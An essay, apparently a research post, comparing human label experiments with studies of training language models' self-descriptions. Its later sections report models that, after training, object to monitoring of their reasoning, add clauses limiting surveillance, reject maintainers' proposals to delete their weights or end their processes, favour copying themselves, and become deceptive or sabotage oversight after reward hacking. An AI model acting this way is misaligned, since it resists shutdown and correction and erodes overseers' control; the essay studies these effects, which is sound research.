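In 2011 Christopher Bryan and three colleagues reported that a label can influence people's behaviour before they have done anything to earn it. The researchers gave people ten survey questions about a coming election. Half read questions such as how important it was to them "to vote", and the other half read the same questions with "to be a voter". Earlier research had found that people consider a trait stronger and more lasting when they describe it with a noun ("I am a basketball fan") than with a verb ("I watch basketball a lot"). Bryan and his colleagues reasoned that the noun would make voting a chance to become a certain kind of person.

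In their first experiment, with 34 people, those who read the noun were more interested in registering to vote (4.4 compared with 3.4 on a five-point scale). In the next two experiments, the researchers checked official records to see who had voted. *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues* (Gerber, Huber and Fang, 2020) compares these two experiments with three larger ones that Gerber, Huber and others ran later.

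| Election | People | Turnout after "to vote" | Change with "to be a voter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, president, 2008 | 88 | 81.8% | +13.7 points |
| New Jersey, governor, 2009 | 214 | 79.0% | +10.9 |
| Primaries in three states, 2014 | 4,468 | 31.1% | −1.0 |
| Three governors and a mayor, 2015 | 3,078 | 44% | −2 |
| Seven states, president, 2016 | 1,678 | 78.5% | −2.6 |

The 2011 effects are much larger than those usually found in election research. *Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2016) reports that a phone call from a live volunteer, one of the best methods known, raises turnout by about 2.9 percentage points. In California, only 18.2 per cent of the people who read the verb failed to vote, so to raise turnout by 13.7 points the noun would have had to bring out three-quarters of those who would otherwise have stayed at home.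 The experiment had 88 participants, so the difference amounted to about six voters.

In the 2014 test, callers read the two sets of questions over the phone in the last four days before the primaries. The noun had no detectable effect on turnout, with a confidence interval from 3.8 percentage points lower to 1.8 points higher. People who heard the noun did give more favourable answers about being a voter on seven of the ten questions, which shows that they responded to the wording.

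### The dispute over the voter experiments

Bryan and two of his original colleagues replied that people would have little desire to claim the identity of voter in a dull primary. Nearly half of the primaries in the test had only one candidate. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016) answered in *Reply to Bryan et al* that the 2011 article had mentioned no such condition, and that efforts to raise turnout usually work less well in high-profile elections. In districts where the closest primary was decided by less than five percentage points, the noun raised turnout by 0.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7.

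In 2018 Gerber, Huber and Albert Fang published their 2015 test, run in more prominent elections, and again reported no effect. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, reanalysed the data and disagreed, objecting that the published analysis adjusted for 95 variables, many of them closely related, which made the estimate depend too heavily on a few participants. They also pointed out that some people had answered the survey after voting. In Houston, 39 per cent of all votes were cast before the experiment began.

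The original experiments had surveyed people only on the day before the election or early on election day. When Bryan and his co-authors looked only at people surveyed the day before, the noun raised turnout by 5.8 points. A gap that large in the predicted direction would occur by chance 3.6 per cent of the time. They then ran 270 versions of the analysis that they considered reasonable, varying the adjustments and the combination of days. The noun had a significant positive effect in 137 of them, and the median effect was 3.6 points. To see how often chance would produce this, they shuffled the record of who had read which wording 10,000 times. At least 137 versions were significant in 3.1 per cent of the shuffles.

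This reanalysis makes it hard to count the 2015 experiment as clear evidence of no effect. The reanalysis is weaker as evidence for an effect, because Bryan and colleagues chose the analyses after seeing the data. They found that the noun worked one or two days before the election but not three days before, a cut-off that nobody had predicted. Even their estimate of 3.6 points is only a third of the smaller effect from 2011.

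Replication Index's blog post *Christopher J. Bryan claims replicators p-hack to get non-significant results* (2019) challenged the original results. The three 2011 experiments had p-values between 0.018 and 0.044, not far below the usual limit of 0.05. From these figures, the post estimated that each experiment had about a 60 per cent chance of finding a significant effect, and argued that three successes out of three were suspicious. But at those odds, three successes would happen about one time in five, so they are weak evidence of a problem. The argument is stronger if the researchers reported only their successes, because the 60 per cent estimate would then be too high.

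Gerber, Huber and Fang used the 2016 presidential election to address most of the objections. They registered their analysis in advance and gave people the survey online the day before the election. Turnout was 75.9 per cent with the noun, 78.5 per cent with the verb and 77.8 per cent among people who answered questions about shopping. The standard error of the difference between noun and verb was 2.0 points, so the confidence interval runs from about 6.5 points lower with the noun to 1.3 points higher. This interval excludes both the original effects and the 3.6 points from the reanalysis.

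A defender of the noun effect could still point to Michigan, Ohio and Pennsylvania, where the race was close. Turnout there was 0.8 points higher with the noun wording, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect of four or five points. Gerber and colleagues also could not identify everyone who tended to vote early, so some participants may have voted before they saw the survey.

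The average effect of the noun across all five experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones, is roughly −0.9 points. Replacing the published 2015 result with 2.9 points, the median when Bryan and colleagues included their opponents' choices of analysis, raises the average to about +0.5. Leaving out the primaries as well raises it to about +1.6, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Even on assumptions that favour the original claim, the evidence doesn't show that the noun gets people to vote.

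### Cheaters and helpers

Bryan also tested a label that people would want to avoid. In *When Cheating Would Make You a Cheater*, Bryan, Adams and Monin (2013) asked students to think of a number and paid them if they said it was even. The instructions told one group that the researchers could not know "whether you are cheating" and the other that they could not know "whether you're a cheater". According to Stanford GSB (2012), the business school where Monin teaches, only about one in five students in the "cheater" group claimed an even number, roughly the share who would have thought of one. Students in the "cheating" group claimed even numbers more often.

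This finding has replicated better than the one about voters. The entry *When cheating would make you a cheater* in FORRT's replication catalogue lists two replications, both classified as successful based on their abstracts. A 2020 paper reproduced the result in its first experiment. Savir and Gamliel (2018) combined five experiments and found a small effect.

Children also seem to respond to noun labels. In 2014 Bryan, Allison Master and Gregory Walton reported that young children helped more after an adult talked to them about "being a helper" than after talk of "helping". Emily Foster-Hanson and colleagues later asked four- and five-year-olds either to "be helpers" or to "help", and had them run into difficulties while trying. Afterwards, the children asked to be helpers helped less than the others. A child who spills the milk after being asked to be a helper may conclude that she isn't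 one, rather than seeing the spill as an accident.

### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that people treat a label as evidence about themselves, just as they treat their own actions. Someone who is told she is generous learns that an observer has judged her so. A label could also offer a reputation people want to earn, in others' eyes or their own, which is how Bryan explains the voter experiments. Or it could tell people how others expect them to behave. These explanations lead to different predictions about when a label will work.

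| | Should work when | Should fail when | Should backfire when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about oneself | The person is unsure of her character and trusts the speaker's judgement | She already knows what she is like, or the speaker flatters everyone | The label is bad, or she fails at what a good label implies |
| A reputation worth earning | She wants the reputation and can still earn it by acting | She doesn't care about it, or the act wouldn't earn it | She feels she has already earned it, or failure puts it out of reach |
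| What others expect | She cares what the speaker thinks, and the speaker may find out | The act is private, or nobody present knows about the label | The label suggests that people expect her to behave badly, or she resents the pressure |

The Bayes formula for the pram, applied to a label instead of an act, shows why the speaker's judgement matters to the first explanation. If the collector praises 60 per cent of generous donors and 20 per cent of the others, her praise is as strong evidence for a donor as carrying the pram was for the woman at the station. If she praises 95 per cent of generous donors and 90 per cent of the others, a donor who was 50 per cent confident that he was generous becomes only about 51 per cent confident. Kraut's collector praised donors at random, so her praise was not evidence of generosity, but the donors could not have known that.

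This explanation fits Kraut's donors and the signers whom Burger and Caldwell called helpful, because someone had seen both groups do something good. It doesn't predict an effect in the voter experiments, because asking how important it is "to be a voter" doesn't tell respondents that they are voters.

The idea that people act to earn a reputation they want predicts an effect on voters, at least when the election matters to them, so the 2016 result counts against it. The "cheater" experiment is more favourable. Students were told that nobody could find out who had cheated, so they could only have been protecting their reputation in their own eyes. However, it is hard to judge in advance whether an identity is attractive enough. In National Geographic's *The power of nouns*, Bryan says that "energy saver" and "environmentalist" don't seem desirable enough to work, and that he had not yet had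 success with "energy hog", a label people should want to avoid. If researchers can decide only afterwards which identities people want, they can make the explanation fit almost any result.

This account does explain why a flattering label might make people behave worse, as in moral licensing, since they may feel they have nothing left to prove. But the evidence for licensing is weak, so this is only a small point in the account's favour.

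Expectations could easily explain the tidy children, who may have wanted to please the adults who praised them. They are less likely to explain Kraut's donors, because the second collector came from another charity and didn't know about the label. Learning what others want also isn't enough, since "you should be tidy" states a wish more directly than "you are tidy" but worked less well. People may need to hear that others already believe they will behave well.

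One message in the 2014 election experiment was closer to this last idea. It told people that many citizens of their state were expected to vote, and it raised turnout by 2.1 points compared with a question about grocery shopping. The noun survey raised turnout by 0.9 points and the verb survey by 1.3, neither significantly. The message was also much shorter than these ten-question surveys, and its advantage over them could be chance, so this is only weak evidence that stating an expectation raises turnout more than using a noun.

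In large field experiments by the American Red Cross, appeals that reminded people they had given before brought in more donations, and the reminder worked better on more regular donors. The first explanation predicts the opposite, because regular donors already have plenty of evidence that they give. The reminder may have brought to mind an identity they already had and wanted to live up to.

### How strong the evidence is

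The evidence that labels can change behaviour is moderate at best, and it varies with the kind of label. Praise for something a person has just done has the most consistent support, but the experiments are small, and Kraut's result could be partly due to donors his second collector never reached. Labels that threaten a person's view of herself as honest probably have a small effect. Changing "vote" to "be a voter" has little or no effect, although its reported effect was once the most impressive finding.

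There is even less evidence that labels work by changing how people see themselves. Most of these experiments measured only behaviour, and in the 2014 voter experiment, more favourable answers about being a voter did not lead to more voting. Burger and Caldwell found that self-view and behaviour changed together, but in Gorassini and Olson's earlier study, seeing themselves as more helpful did not make people correspondingly more likely to agree to a larger request.

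## What models do after their self-descriptions are trained

GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious. In *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), James Chua, Jan Betley, Samuel Marks and Owain Evans trained it to say that it is conscious and looked for other changes. This was much like Kraut's collector telling donors that they were generous. The training data was 600 short questions and answers in which the assistant said it was conscious and had feelings, but still called itself an AI. None of the answers dealt with being shut down, being monitored or having more autonomy.

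The researchers then asked about 20 such preferences, both in single questions and in longer conversations run by an automated auditor. The trained model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. It also expressed objections to people monitoring its reasoning, a desire for more autonomy and for a memory that lasted between conversations, and the view that AI models deserve moral consideration. Its answers showed more empathy towards people. Its answers about having a physical body, or about people attacking it to find its weaknesses, did not clearly change.

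The researchers also trained one version to say it was not conscious and another to say it was running on a toaster. Neither showed the same broad shift, which suggests that training a model to make any strange claim about itself is not enough to cause it. A version that claimed to be a conscious human behaved somewhat differently from the one that claimed to be a conscious AI, so imitation of people in general is probably not the whole explanation.

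GPT-4.1 would hardly ever have given the training answers unprompted, and training on improbable answers changes a model's logits most. One of the researchers therefore repeated the training with answers that GPT-4.1 had written itself, and the preferences shifted even more. Those answers were longer and contained more about consciousness, which may explain the larger shift, but the shift evidently didn't depend on the answers being improbable.

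Two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted in the same directions but less. GPT-4.1 shifted much further when the researchers instructed it to act as if it were conscious instead of fine-tuning it. That instruction encourages role-play, so the result doesn't show that a claim has more effect in a prompt than in training. Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1, which say they are unsure whether they are conscious, expressed similar preferences without extra training, although Anthropic may have trained some of those preferences directly.

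Most of this evidence concerns what the models said. In one of the few tests of what they did, a simulated user asked the trained GPT-4.1 to contribute to a proposal for analysing models' reasoning, and it sometimes added clauses to limit this surveillance. It did so openly, and the researchers never saw it sabotage a task. It also kept helping with tasks that it said conflicted with its preferences.

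*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* used the same 600 examples on models that already gave harmful advice. Training those models to claim consciousness reduced their harmful replies about as much as training them to deny it did. Both sets of examples present the assistant as an AI reflecting on its own nature, which may have partly restored its usual character.

### Telling a model what "I" refers to

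Chua and colleagues gave a model a new property, whereas Hao and Ho changed what a model took "I" to refer to. They wrote 100 questions about identity, used an AI model to rephrase each one 11 times, and generated answers under each definition of "I". The answers covered what the model is, what counts as the same individual and when that individual ends. For example, if "I" refers to the model's weights, the individual ends when that exact set of weights no longer exists anywhere. If "I" refers to the model family, changing one member does not change the individual.

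The filtered answers contained no statement that ending is bad, but they identified which events would end each model. That information is enough for a model to reject those events if it already tends to avoid its own end.

The main increases that Hao and Ho report in rejections of the maintainer's proposals range from 8 percentage points for the goal to 52 for the running process. They describe these as changes from the untrained models, but their results for individual models don't support that. Averaging those results gives increases of 18, 32 and 43 points for the weights, process and family, no change for the goal, and a fall of 6 points for preferences. The published figures are much closer to the gap between models trained on the matching definition and models trained on the other four.

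| What the maintainer proposes to end or replace | Rejected by untrained models | Rejected after training on the matching definition | Rejected after training on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| Running process | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Model family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

The untrained averages are less reliable than they look because gpt-oss-120b, one of the five models, usually refused to answer before training, giving a decision about its weights in only 9 of 64 attempts. Even so, the table shows that training made models more protective of their weights, process or family when they had learned to identify with it, and generally more willing to give up anything they had learned was not them. Untrained models almost always refused to have their preferences replaced, so training could hardly raise the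 refusal rate there.

Some of the changes don't follow from the definitions. Models trained on the process or preference definition became about 33 points more likely to reject ending the model family, although neither definition gives them a reason to protect it.

Hao and Ho also asked about identical copies, which have the same weights, goal, preferences and family as the current model but run as separate processes. The table gives the percentage of answers that called such a copy "me", approved replacing the current model, or approved making another copy.

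| Trained to identify with | Identical copy is "me" | Approved replacement by identical copy | Approved replacement by unrelated model | Approved copying itself | Approved copying an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% | 0% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% | 19% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% | 16% |
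| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% | 25% |
| Running process | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% | 13% |

Both replacement scenarios involved deleting the current model's weights. Models trained on the weights definition usually approved the replacement when an identical copy would continue elsewhere and usually refused when the replacement was unrelated, so they can't have been reacting only to the mention of deleted weights. Models trained on the process definition refused in both cases, which is consistent with the idea that a model ends when its process ends.

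Training raised models' approval of copying themselves in four of the five models, although the definitions do not explain why a model would want more copies of itself. In Gemma, approval fell from 69 per cent to 12 per cent or less under the four definitions that allow for copies. Training also made the models more willing to copy an unrelated model, so part of the increase was a greater tolerance of copying in general.

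The copying scenarios were again only written choices, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once.

### A new premise

A commenter on the consciousness study proposed a simpler explanation for its results. GPT-4.1 may already have had views about how people should treat a conscious AI, and the training only led it to apply them to itself:

1. Deleting a conscious AI is wrong.
2. I am a conscious AI.
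3. Deleting me is wrong.

On this account, training changes the second step, and the rest follows by ordinary reasoning. To check this, the commenter asked GPT-4.1 without the training to imagine a new type of AI that was certainly conscious and to rate 20 ways of treating or designing it from −5 (bad) to 5 (good). It gave moral consideration a 5, greater autonomy a 4, monitoring its reasoning a −2 and deleting its weights a −4. It gave attacking the AI to find weaknesses a 0, and training had not clearly changed the model's responses on that topic either. Across all 20 items, the ratings correlated at 0.77 with the consciousness study's results.

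This was one reply to one prompt, but a correlation of 0.77 accounts for about 59 per cent of the variation, which is a lot for such a quick check. Chua replied that the preferences could reasonably be said to come from pre-training, and that by "new" he and his colleagues meant only that GPT-4.1 did not express them before. He was more interested in why models differ. The commenter suggested that they may differ because their general moral views do, since Claude gave somewhat different ratings for a conscious AI.

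The premise account makes a more exact prediction than the commenter tested. If p is the probability that the model gives to being conscious, each preference should shift by about

(p after training − p before) × (rating if conscious − rating if not)

Suppose training raises p from 0.02 to 0.98, and the untrained model rates deletion at −4 for a conscious AI and 0 for any other. Its rating of its own deletion should then fall by 3.84 points. But if it thinks any AI, conscious or not, should care about people, its two ratings on that question are equal and training should not shift its answer. The commenter asked only about conscious AIs, so the correlation could partly reflect views that GPT-4.1 holds about every AI.

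Most of Hao and Ho's results fit the same pattern. If a model already prefers not to end, training it to see itself as its weights should make it refuse to have them deleted unless a copy survives. A model trained to see itself as a family of models has no such reason to protect one set of weights, and models trained this way rejected deletion only 5 per cent of the time.

### Premise or identity

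In the human experiments, the labels with the strongest evidence behind them described how a person had just behaved. Calling something "conscious" implies much less about how it behaves. Most of the preferences that shifted in GPT-4.1 concern what people may do to it, and a moral view about how conscious beings should be treated is enough to produce those preferences.

Asking the trained model about deleting a different conscious AI would help to show whether it is reasoning from a premise or has acquired an identity to defend. If it is reasoning from a premise, it should object to that deletion as strongly as to its own, whereas a model defending an identity should object more strongly to its own.

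Hao and Ho's comparisons with unrelated models give mixed evidence that trained models favour themselves. After training on the four definitions that allow for copies, models approved copying themselves 20 to 27 percentage points more often than copying an unrelated model, compared with 15 points before training, which suggests a small preference for themselves. Three of the models also chose how to set up a successor, both for themselves and for an unrelated model. Those trained on the family, goal or preference definition made their own successor keep the thing they identified with in 93 to 97 per cent of answers, and did the same for the unrelated model's successor in 80 to 93 per cent, so they were mostly applying a general rule about continuity. They may not have learned this rule from the training, since untrained models also nearly always chose to pass on existing preferences.

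Researchers could also change the model's moral view before its self-description. They could train GPT-4.1 to hold that people may freely monitor conscious AIs, then train it to claim consciousness. If the model reasons from that moral view, it would accept monitoring. If claiming consciousness instead makes it act like a character from fiction, such as a conscious machine that resents its makers, it might object anyway.

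Chua suggested reversing the experiment by training a model to value the privacy of its reasoning and checking whether it then claims to be conscious. Valuing privacy does not make anyone conscious, so the three-step argument does not work backwards, but a learned association between the two could work in both directions, as the formula for small training steps would suggest. A positive result would still be ambiguous, because a model might treat its wish for privacy as evidence that it is conscious.

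For now, reasoning from a premise is the better explanation of the stated preferences, because it explains so many of them with views the model already had. It explains the increase in empathy and the wish for copies less well. The kind of identity effect psychologists looked for in people would be easier to recognise in unprompted conduct, but neither study includes much of that.

### Self-reports that don't match conduct

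If self-descriptions guide behaviour, models that describe themselves differently should generally behave differently. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models standard questionnaires about personality and self-control, then tested them on tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model was told that some cards carried penalties and chose how many to turn over. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, and then a user disagreed with its answer.

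About 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent went in the direction found in people, when chance would give 50. Larger models matched the human direction somewhat more often. Qwen3-235B, the only model clearly above chance, matched it in 82 per cent of comparisons.

Han and colleagues also used prompts to give the models a personality. Models with an agreeable persona rated themselves as far more agreeable, but they were hardly more likely to give in to the user. Models with a self-controlled persona rated their self-control higher, but they didn't reliably change how many cards they turned over.

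These personas came from prompts, so the experiment provides little evidence about what training would do. It also relies on the assumption that a trait should lead to the same conduct in a model as in a person. An agreeable assistant could be warm towards a user and still stick to its answer about a moral dilemma without contradicting its self-description.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, avoided this problem by asking models to predict the same behaviour they measured. For instance, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back in each school or university subject, then asked the model how often it would do so in each one. They repeated this with nine sets of tests on topics such as bias, lying under pressure and cheating, and calculated how well various predictions tracked the differences in behaviour between situations.

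| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

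A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about AI agents in general, and they fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own. Newer and larger models were not clearly better at predicting themselves. But models did estimate lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for a typical AI agent. The gap was about 15 percentage points when they had only a description to go on.

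This can be consistent with the results from the trivia models, whose self-ratings rose and fell with their harmfulness. A self-description can follow a large change in character and still be useless for smaller differences. Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of a model before and after training that greatly changed its conduct, while the second study compared situations within one model. When Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B how often it would give in to a user, it answered 0 per cent for every subject, so its answers couldn't show where it gives in most.

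Their results also fit the premise account. If a model answers questions about itself from a general theory of AI assistants, then training it to call itself a conscious AI may make it answer from its theory of conscious AIs instead. Its answers would then change on many topics at once, even though it had learned nothing new about its own conduct.

In another experiment, Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour in their training data, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. Training the models' self-descriptions therefore affected their behaviour, but this was not necessarily a label effect, because almost any further training can change behaviour. A label effect would require the behaviour to move towards the new description.

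### Training a model to recognise its own writing

A model can also learn something about itself without learning a new self-description. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B to recognize their own summaries of news articles. The training used 2,000 examples, each showing an article with two summaries, one by the model and one by an older version of Claude.

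They tried this because training that causes emergent misalignment had, in most cases, reduced the models' ability to recognise their own summaries to about chance. It also disrupted their answers to "Who are you?". A GPT-4.1 model trained on unpopular tastes no longer reliably called itself ChatGPT, and one of its answers was "a fan of opera and country fusion". Tagade and colleagues take such answers as a sign that the model's identity has broken up. But the model had just learned to answer questions by stating odd tastes, so it may only have been continuing in that style.

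Self-recognition training undid most of the damage in GPT-4.1. The original model scored 0.03 for misalignment, the damaged model 0.49, and the repaired model between 0.05 and 0.08. However, training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge worked just as well. In Qwen, self-recognition was the weakest of the four remedies.

Self-recognition training worked better as a precaution. When Tagade and colleagues gave it to GPT-4.1 before the harmful training, misalignment was lower on all four measures: repeating common falsehoods, answering open questions badly, disabling oversight and framing a colleague. Each of the alternatives made at least one measure worse. Across the three models, self-recognition was the most consistent precaution, though not always the best. In Qwen, training on correct financial advice first made later training on risky financial advice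 more damaging.

It is less clear that the protection comes from a model recognising itself. GPT-4.1's summaries were consistently longer than Claude's, so it could have passed the training by choosing the longer one. In an earlier round of experiments, the same researchers trained Qwen and Seed to choose the longer summary, and this barely affected their misalignment. That suggests the question of authorship matters for those two models.

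In the earlier experiments, the precaution also worked less well when the self-recognition examples and the harmful examples had the same system prompt. The researchers suggested that a different prompt creates a decoy identity, which absorbs the harmful training. If so, the precaution may be closer to inoculation prompting than to strengthening the model's own character.

Tagade and colleagues next mixed self-descriptions into the harmful training itself, using questions from the consciousness study. In GPT-4.1 this reduced misalignment more than ordinary helpful examples or an inoculation prompt did. It worked much less well on models trained on insecure code, which still gave their usual answer when asked who they were.

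The effect could also go the other way. When the researchers trained the original GPT-4.1 on self-descriptions written by a misaligned version, it became slightly more misaligned than that version. Self-descriptions from an ordinary GPT-4.1 did not have this effect. The content of the descriptions may be responsible, but models can also pick up traits from text that never mentions those traits, as with the lists of numbers written by an owl-loving model. Other text by the misaligned version might therefore have had the same effect.

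Tagade and colleagues tested whether a confused identity causes misalignment by repeating the self-recognition training with random answers about which summary was the model's own. This made Qwen and Seed more misaligned, whether it came before or after the harmful training. OpenAI's safety checks rejected every GPT-4.1 model trained this way. But about half of the random answers were wrong, and this may have caused the misalignment, since Vaugrante and colleagues misaligned GPT-4.1 by training it on wrong answers to trivia questions. Training on random answers to a question unrelated to the model, such as which summary is longer, would show whether the confusion has to be about the model itself.

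## Choice, reward and memory in gradient training

The men in the Stanford experiment knew what they would earn before they told the lie. They could have refused, and they presumably still remembered the lie when they rated the tasks. If Festinger was right, they also felt uncomfortable. Training a language model involves something like each of these conditions, though some of the similarities are little more than a shared name.

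### Rewards of 1 and 20

Men paid one dollar changed their opinions more than men paid twenty, whereas under the basic policy-gradient rule a larger reward produces a larger change. For a token with a probability of 0.02 and a baseline of zero, a reward of 1 raises the logit by 0.98 and a reward of 20 raises it by 19.6.

Many training methods remove the scale. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used a common one called GRPO, in which the model writes several replies to the same prompt and

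advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes four replies, and only one contains the lie that earns a reward. If the reward is 1, the average is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.43 and the lie's advantage is 1.73. If the reward is 20, the average is 5, the standard deviation is 8.66 and the advantage is still 1.73. If all four replies contain the lie and earn the same reward, however large, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

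The scale can return if developers also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, give the formula for the best policy under such a penalty:

final probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 5, a starting probability of 0.02 and no reward for any other reply, a reward of 1 raises the probability to 2.4 per cent and a reward of 20 raises it to 53 per cent. So a larger reward has either a larger effect or the same effect, and none of these rules gives the human result.

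The mistake is to match the reward with the men's pay. Twenty dollars was a reason to lie, and the men knew about it beforehand. A model finishes its reply before the scoring program calculates the reward, and the number goes into the weight update without appearing in the text the model reads. It is more like the surprise certificate in the drawing experiment, which did not reduce the children's interest. An outside justification corresponds to text in the prompt, such as the request for bad behaviour in inoculation prompting. (A model that writes about its grader while reasoning is a partial exception, because the reward is then in its context too.)

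A closer replication of the Stanford experiment would train two copies of a model on the same false praise for a dull task. The training prompts would offer one copy a dollar and the other twenty dollars, and the test prompts would offer nothing. Discounting predicts that the twenty-dollar copy's opinion of the task would change less. Researchers would also need to measure how probable each offer made the praise before training, because even without discounting, training changes a model less when the reply is already more probable.

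### Whose words the model learns from

For the students who wrote essays, choice meant being free to refuse. The closest equivalent in training is whether the model wrote the replies it is trained on. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own replies, while supervised fine-tuning usually uses replies written by someone else.

If writing a reply worked like freely choosing an act, training a model on its own replies should change it considerably. In fact, unselected replies have no effect on average. Suppose a model picks the word "yes" 70 per cent of the time and "no" 30 per cent. Training on a "yes" pushes the logit for "yes" up by 0.3, and training on a "no" pushes it down by 0.7. The average push is

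0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

Dubiński and colleagues had to work around this when they trained models on the models' own wrong trivia answers. They threw out every answer that contained a word beginning with "a", so that the remaining answers would differ slightly from what the model normally wrote. Any systematic change therefore comes from the selection, whether by a filter or a reward.

Training a model on selected replies of its own does change it, but seems to disturb its other abilities less than training it on someone else's text. Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, using the same prompts for both. They trained a small Qwen model on maths, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. As the new skill improved, performance on older, unrelated tasks hardly fell with reinforcement learning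 but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning.

They found that the loss depended on how far training had moved the model's replies on the new task from its original ones. A toy experiment shows why the methods differ. A small network was trained to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Suppose that for a picture of a 4 it gives "4" a probability of 0.5, each other even digit 0.05 and the odd digits 0.3 in total. Reinforcement learning can succeed by moving the 0.3 to the even digits, leaving "4" as the most likely answer. Supervised training on the equally correct label "0" pushes the network towards an answer it would rarely have given.

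When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the supervised labels to keep this movement as small as possible, supervised training preserved old skills better than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on answers from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. These results don't fit the idea that a model must produce the answers itself to keep its old skills, because retention depended on how close the answers were to what it already tended to produce.

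Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of training on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters: training on correct answers from a larger Llama model, training on correct answers the model itself had written before training began, and reinforcement learning. Training on the model's own earlier answers still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Using new answers that the model wrote at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting considerably. Unlike a person's essay, which is still his own act a week later, a model's old answers become less typical of it as its weights change.

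*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) offers an explanation for the damage. In supervised training, a model learns to continue partial replies that someone else began. If the model would rarely have begun a reply that way, the updates can change its behaviour in contexts it seldom reaches, with side effects elsewhere. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) examined the models' internal features and found that supervised training established many new ones early and kept them, whereas reinforcement learning changed features more gradually and added fewer.

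These findings all concern skills, and losing a skill such as arithmetic is different from acquiring a new character. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that what reinforcement learning teaches carries over to unfamiliar mixtures of problems, and that the same is true of supervised training when its examples cover the necessary methods well. A training method could therefore protect old skills and still spread a bad trait widely.

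The evidence on traits is mixed. Dubiński and colleagues found that training on a model's own answers led to less misalignment than training on borrowed ones in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B. When they varied how probable the training answers were for a model, less probable answers led to more misalignment under prompts like those used in training.

Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably keep bad traits from spreading either. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding bad answers caused broad misalignment. They also found that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight, though it did not cause broad misalignment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom report some misalignment from reward hacking outside the company training set-up where Anthropic had found it.

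The amount of training may matter as much as the kind. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested models at intervals during fine-tuning and found that broad misalignment appeared late, after the models had nearly mastered the narrow task. Stopping early eliminated it while keeping an average of 93 per cent of the task performance. This is a problem for the idea that surprising examples cause most of the misalignment, since by then the examples are no longer very surprising and each one changes the model only slightly. A fair comparison of the two kinds of training also has to stop both at the same level of performance.

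### Acts that nobody remembers

Bem's theory requires the woman at the station to remember carrying the pram. A training step changes a model's weights but leaves the model no record of the episode to consult. The model may later recite some of its training text, but that is different from remembering that it gave a certain reply. If people also changed their attitudes because of acts they had forgotten, the human effect would look much more like training.

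Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, reported that people with amnesia do reduce dissonance. They asked 12 people with amnesia and 12 others of similar age to rank 15 art prints. Each person then chose between the pair of prints they had ranked 4th and 10th and the pair they had ranked 6th and 12th. After a distracting task, they ranked all 15 again.

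Psychologists measure the effect as spread, the number of places the chosen items rise plus the number the rejected ones fall. The spread was 2.33 for the people with amnesia and 1.98 for the control group. Both groups were also asked whether they had chosen or rejected the prints they correctly recognised from the choice. The control group were right 91 per cent of the time, and the people with amnesia 44 per cent, no better than guessing. In a second experiment, people partly distracted by another task changed as much as people who were not distracted. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that an act can change an attitude fairly automatically, without conscious memory of the act.

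But Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that this kind of experiment can produce spread even when choosing has no effect. They based the first study in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* partly on the amnesia experiment. Forty students who chose between their 7th- and 9th-ranked prints before the second ranking showed a spread of 2.20. Another 40, who chose only after the second ranking, showed a spread of 1.75, which was not significantly different from the first group's.

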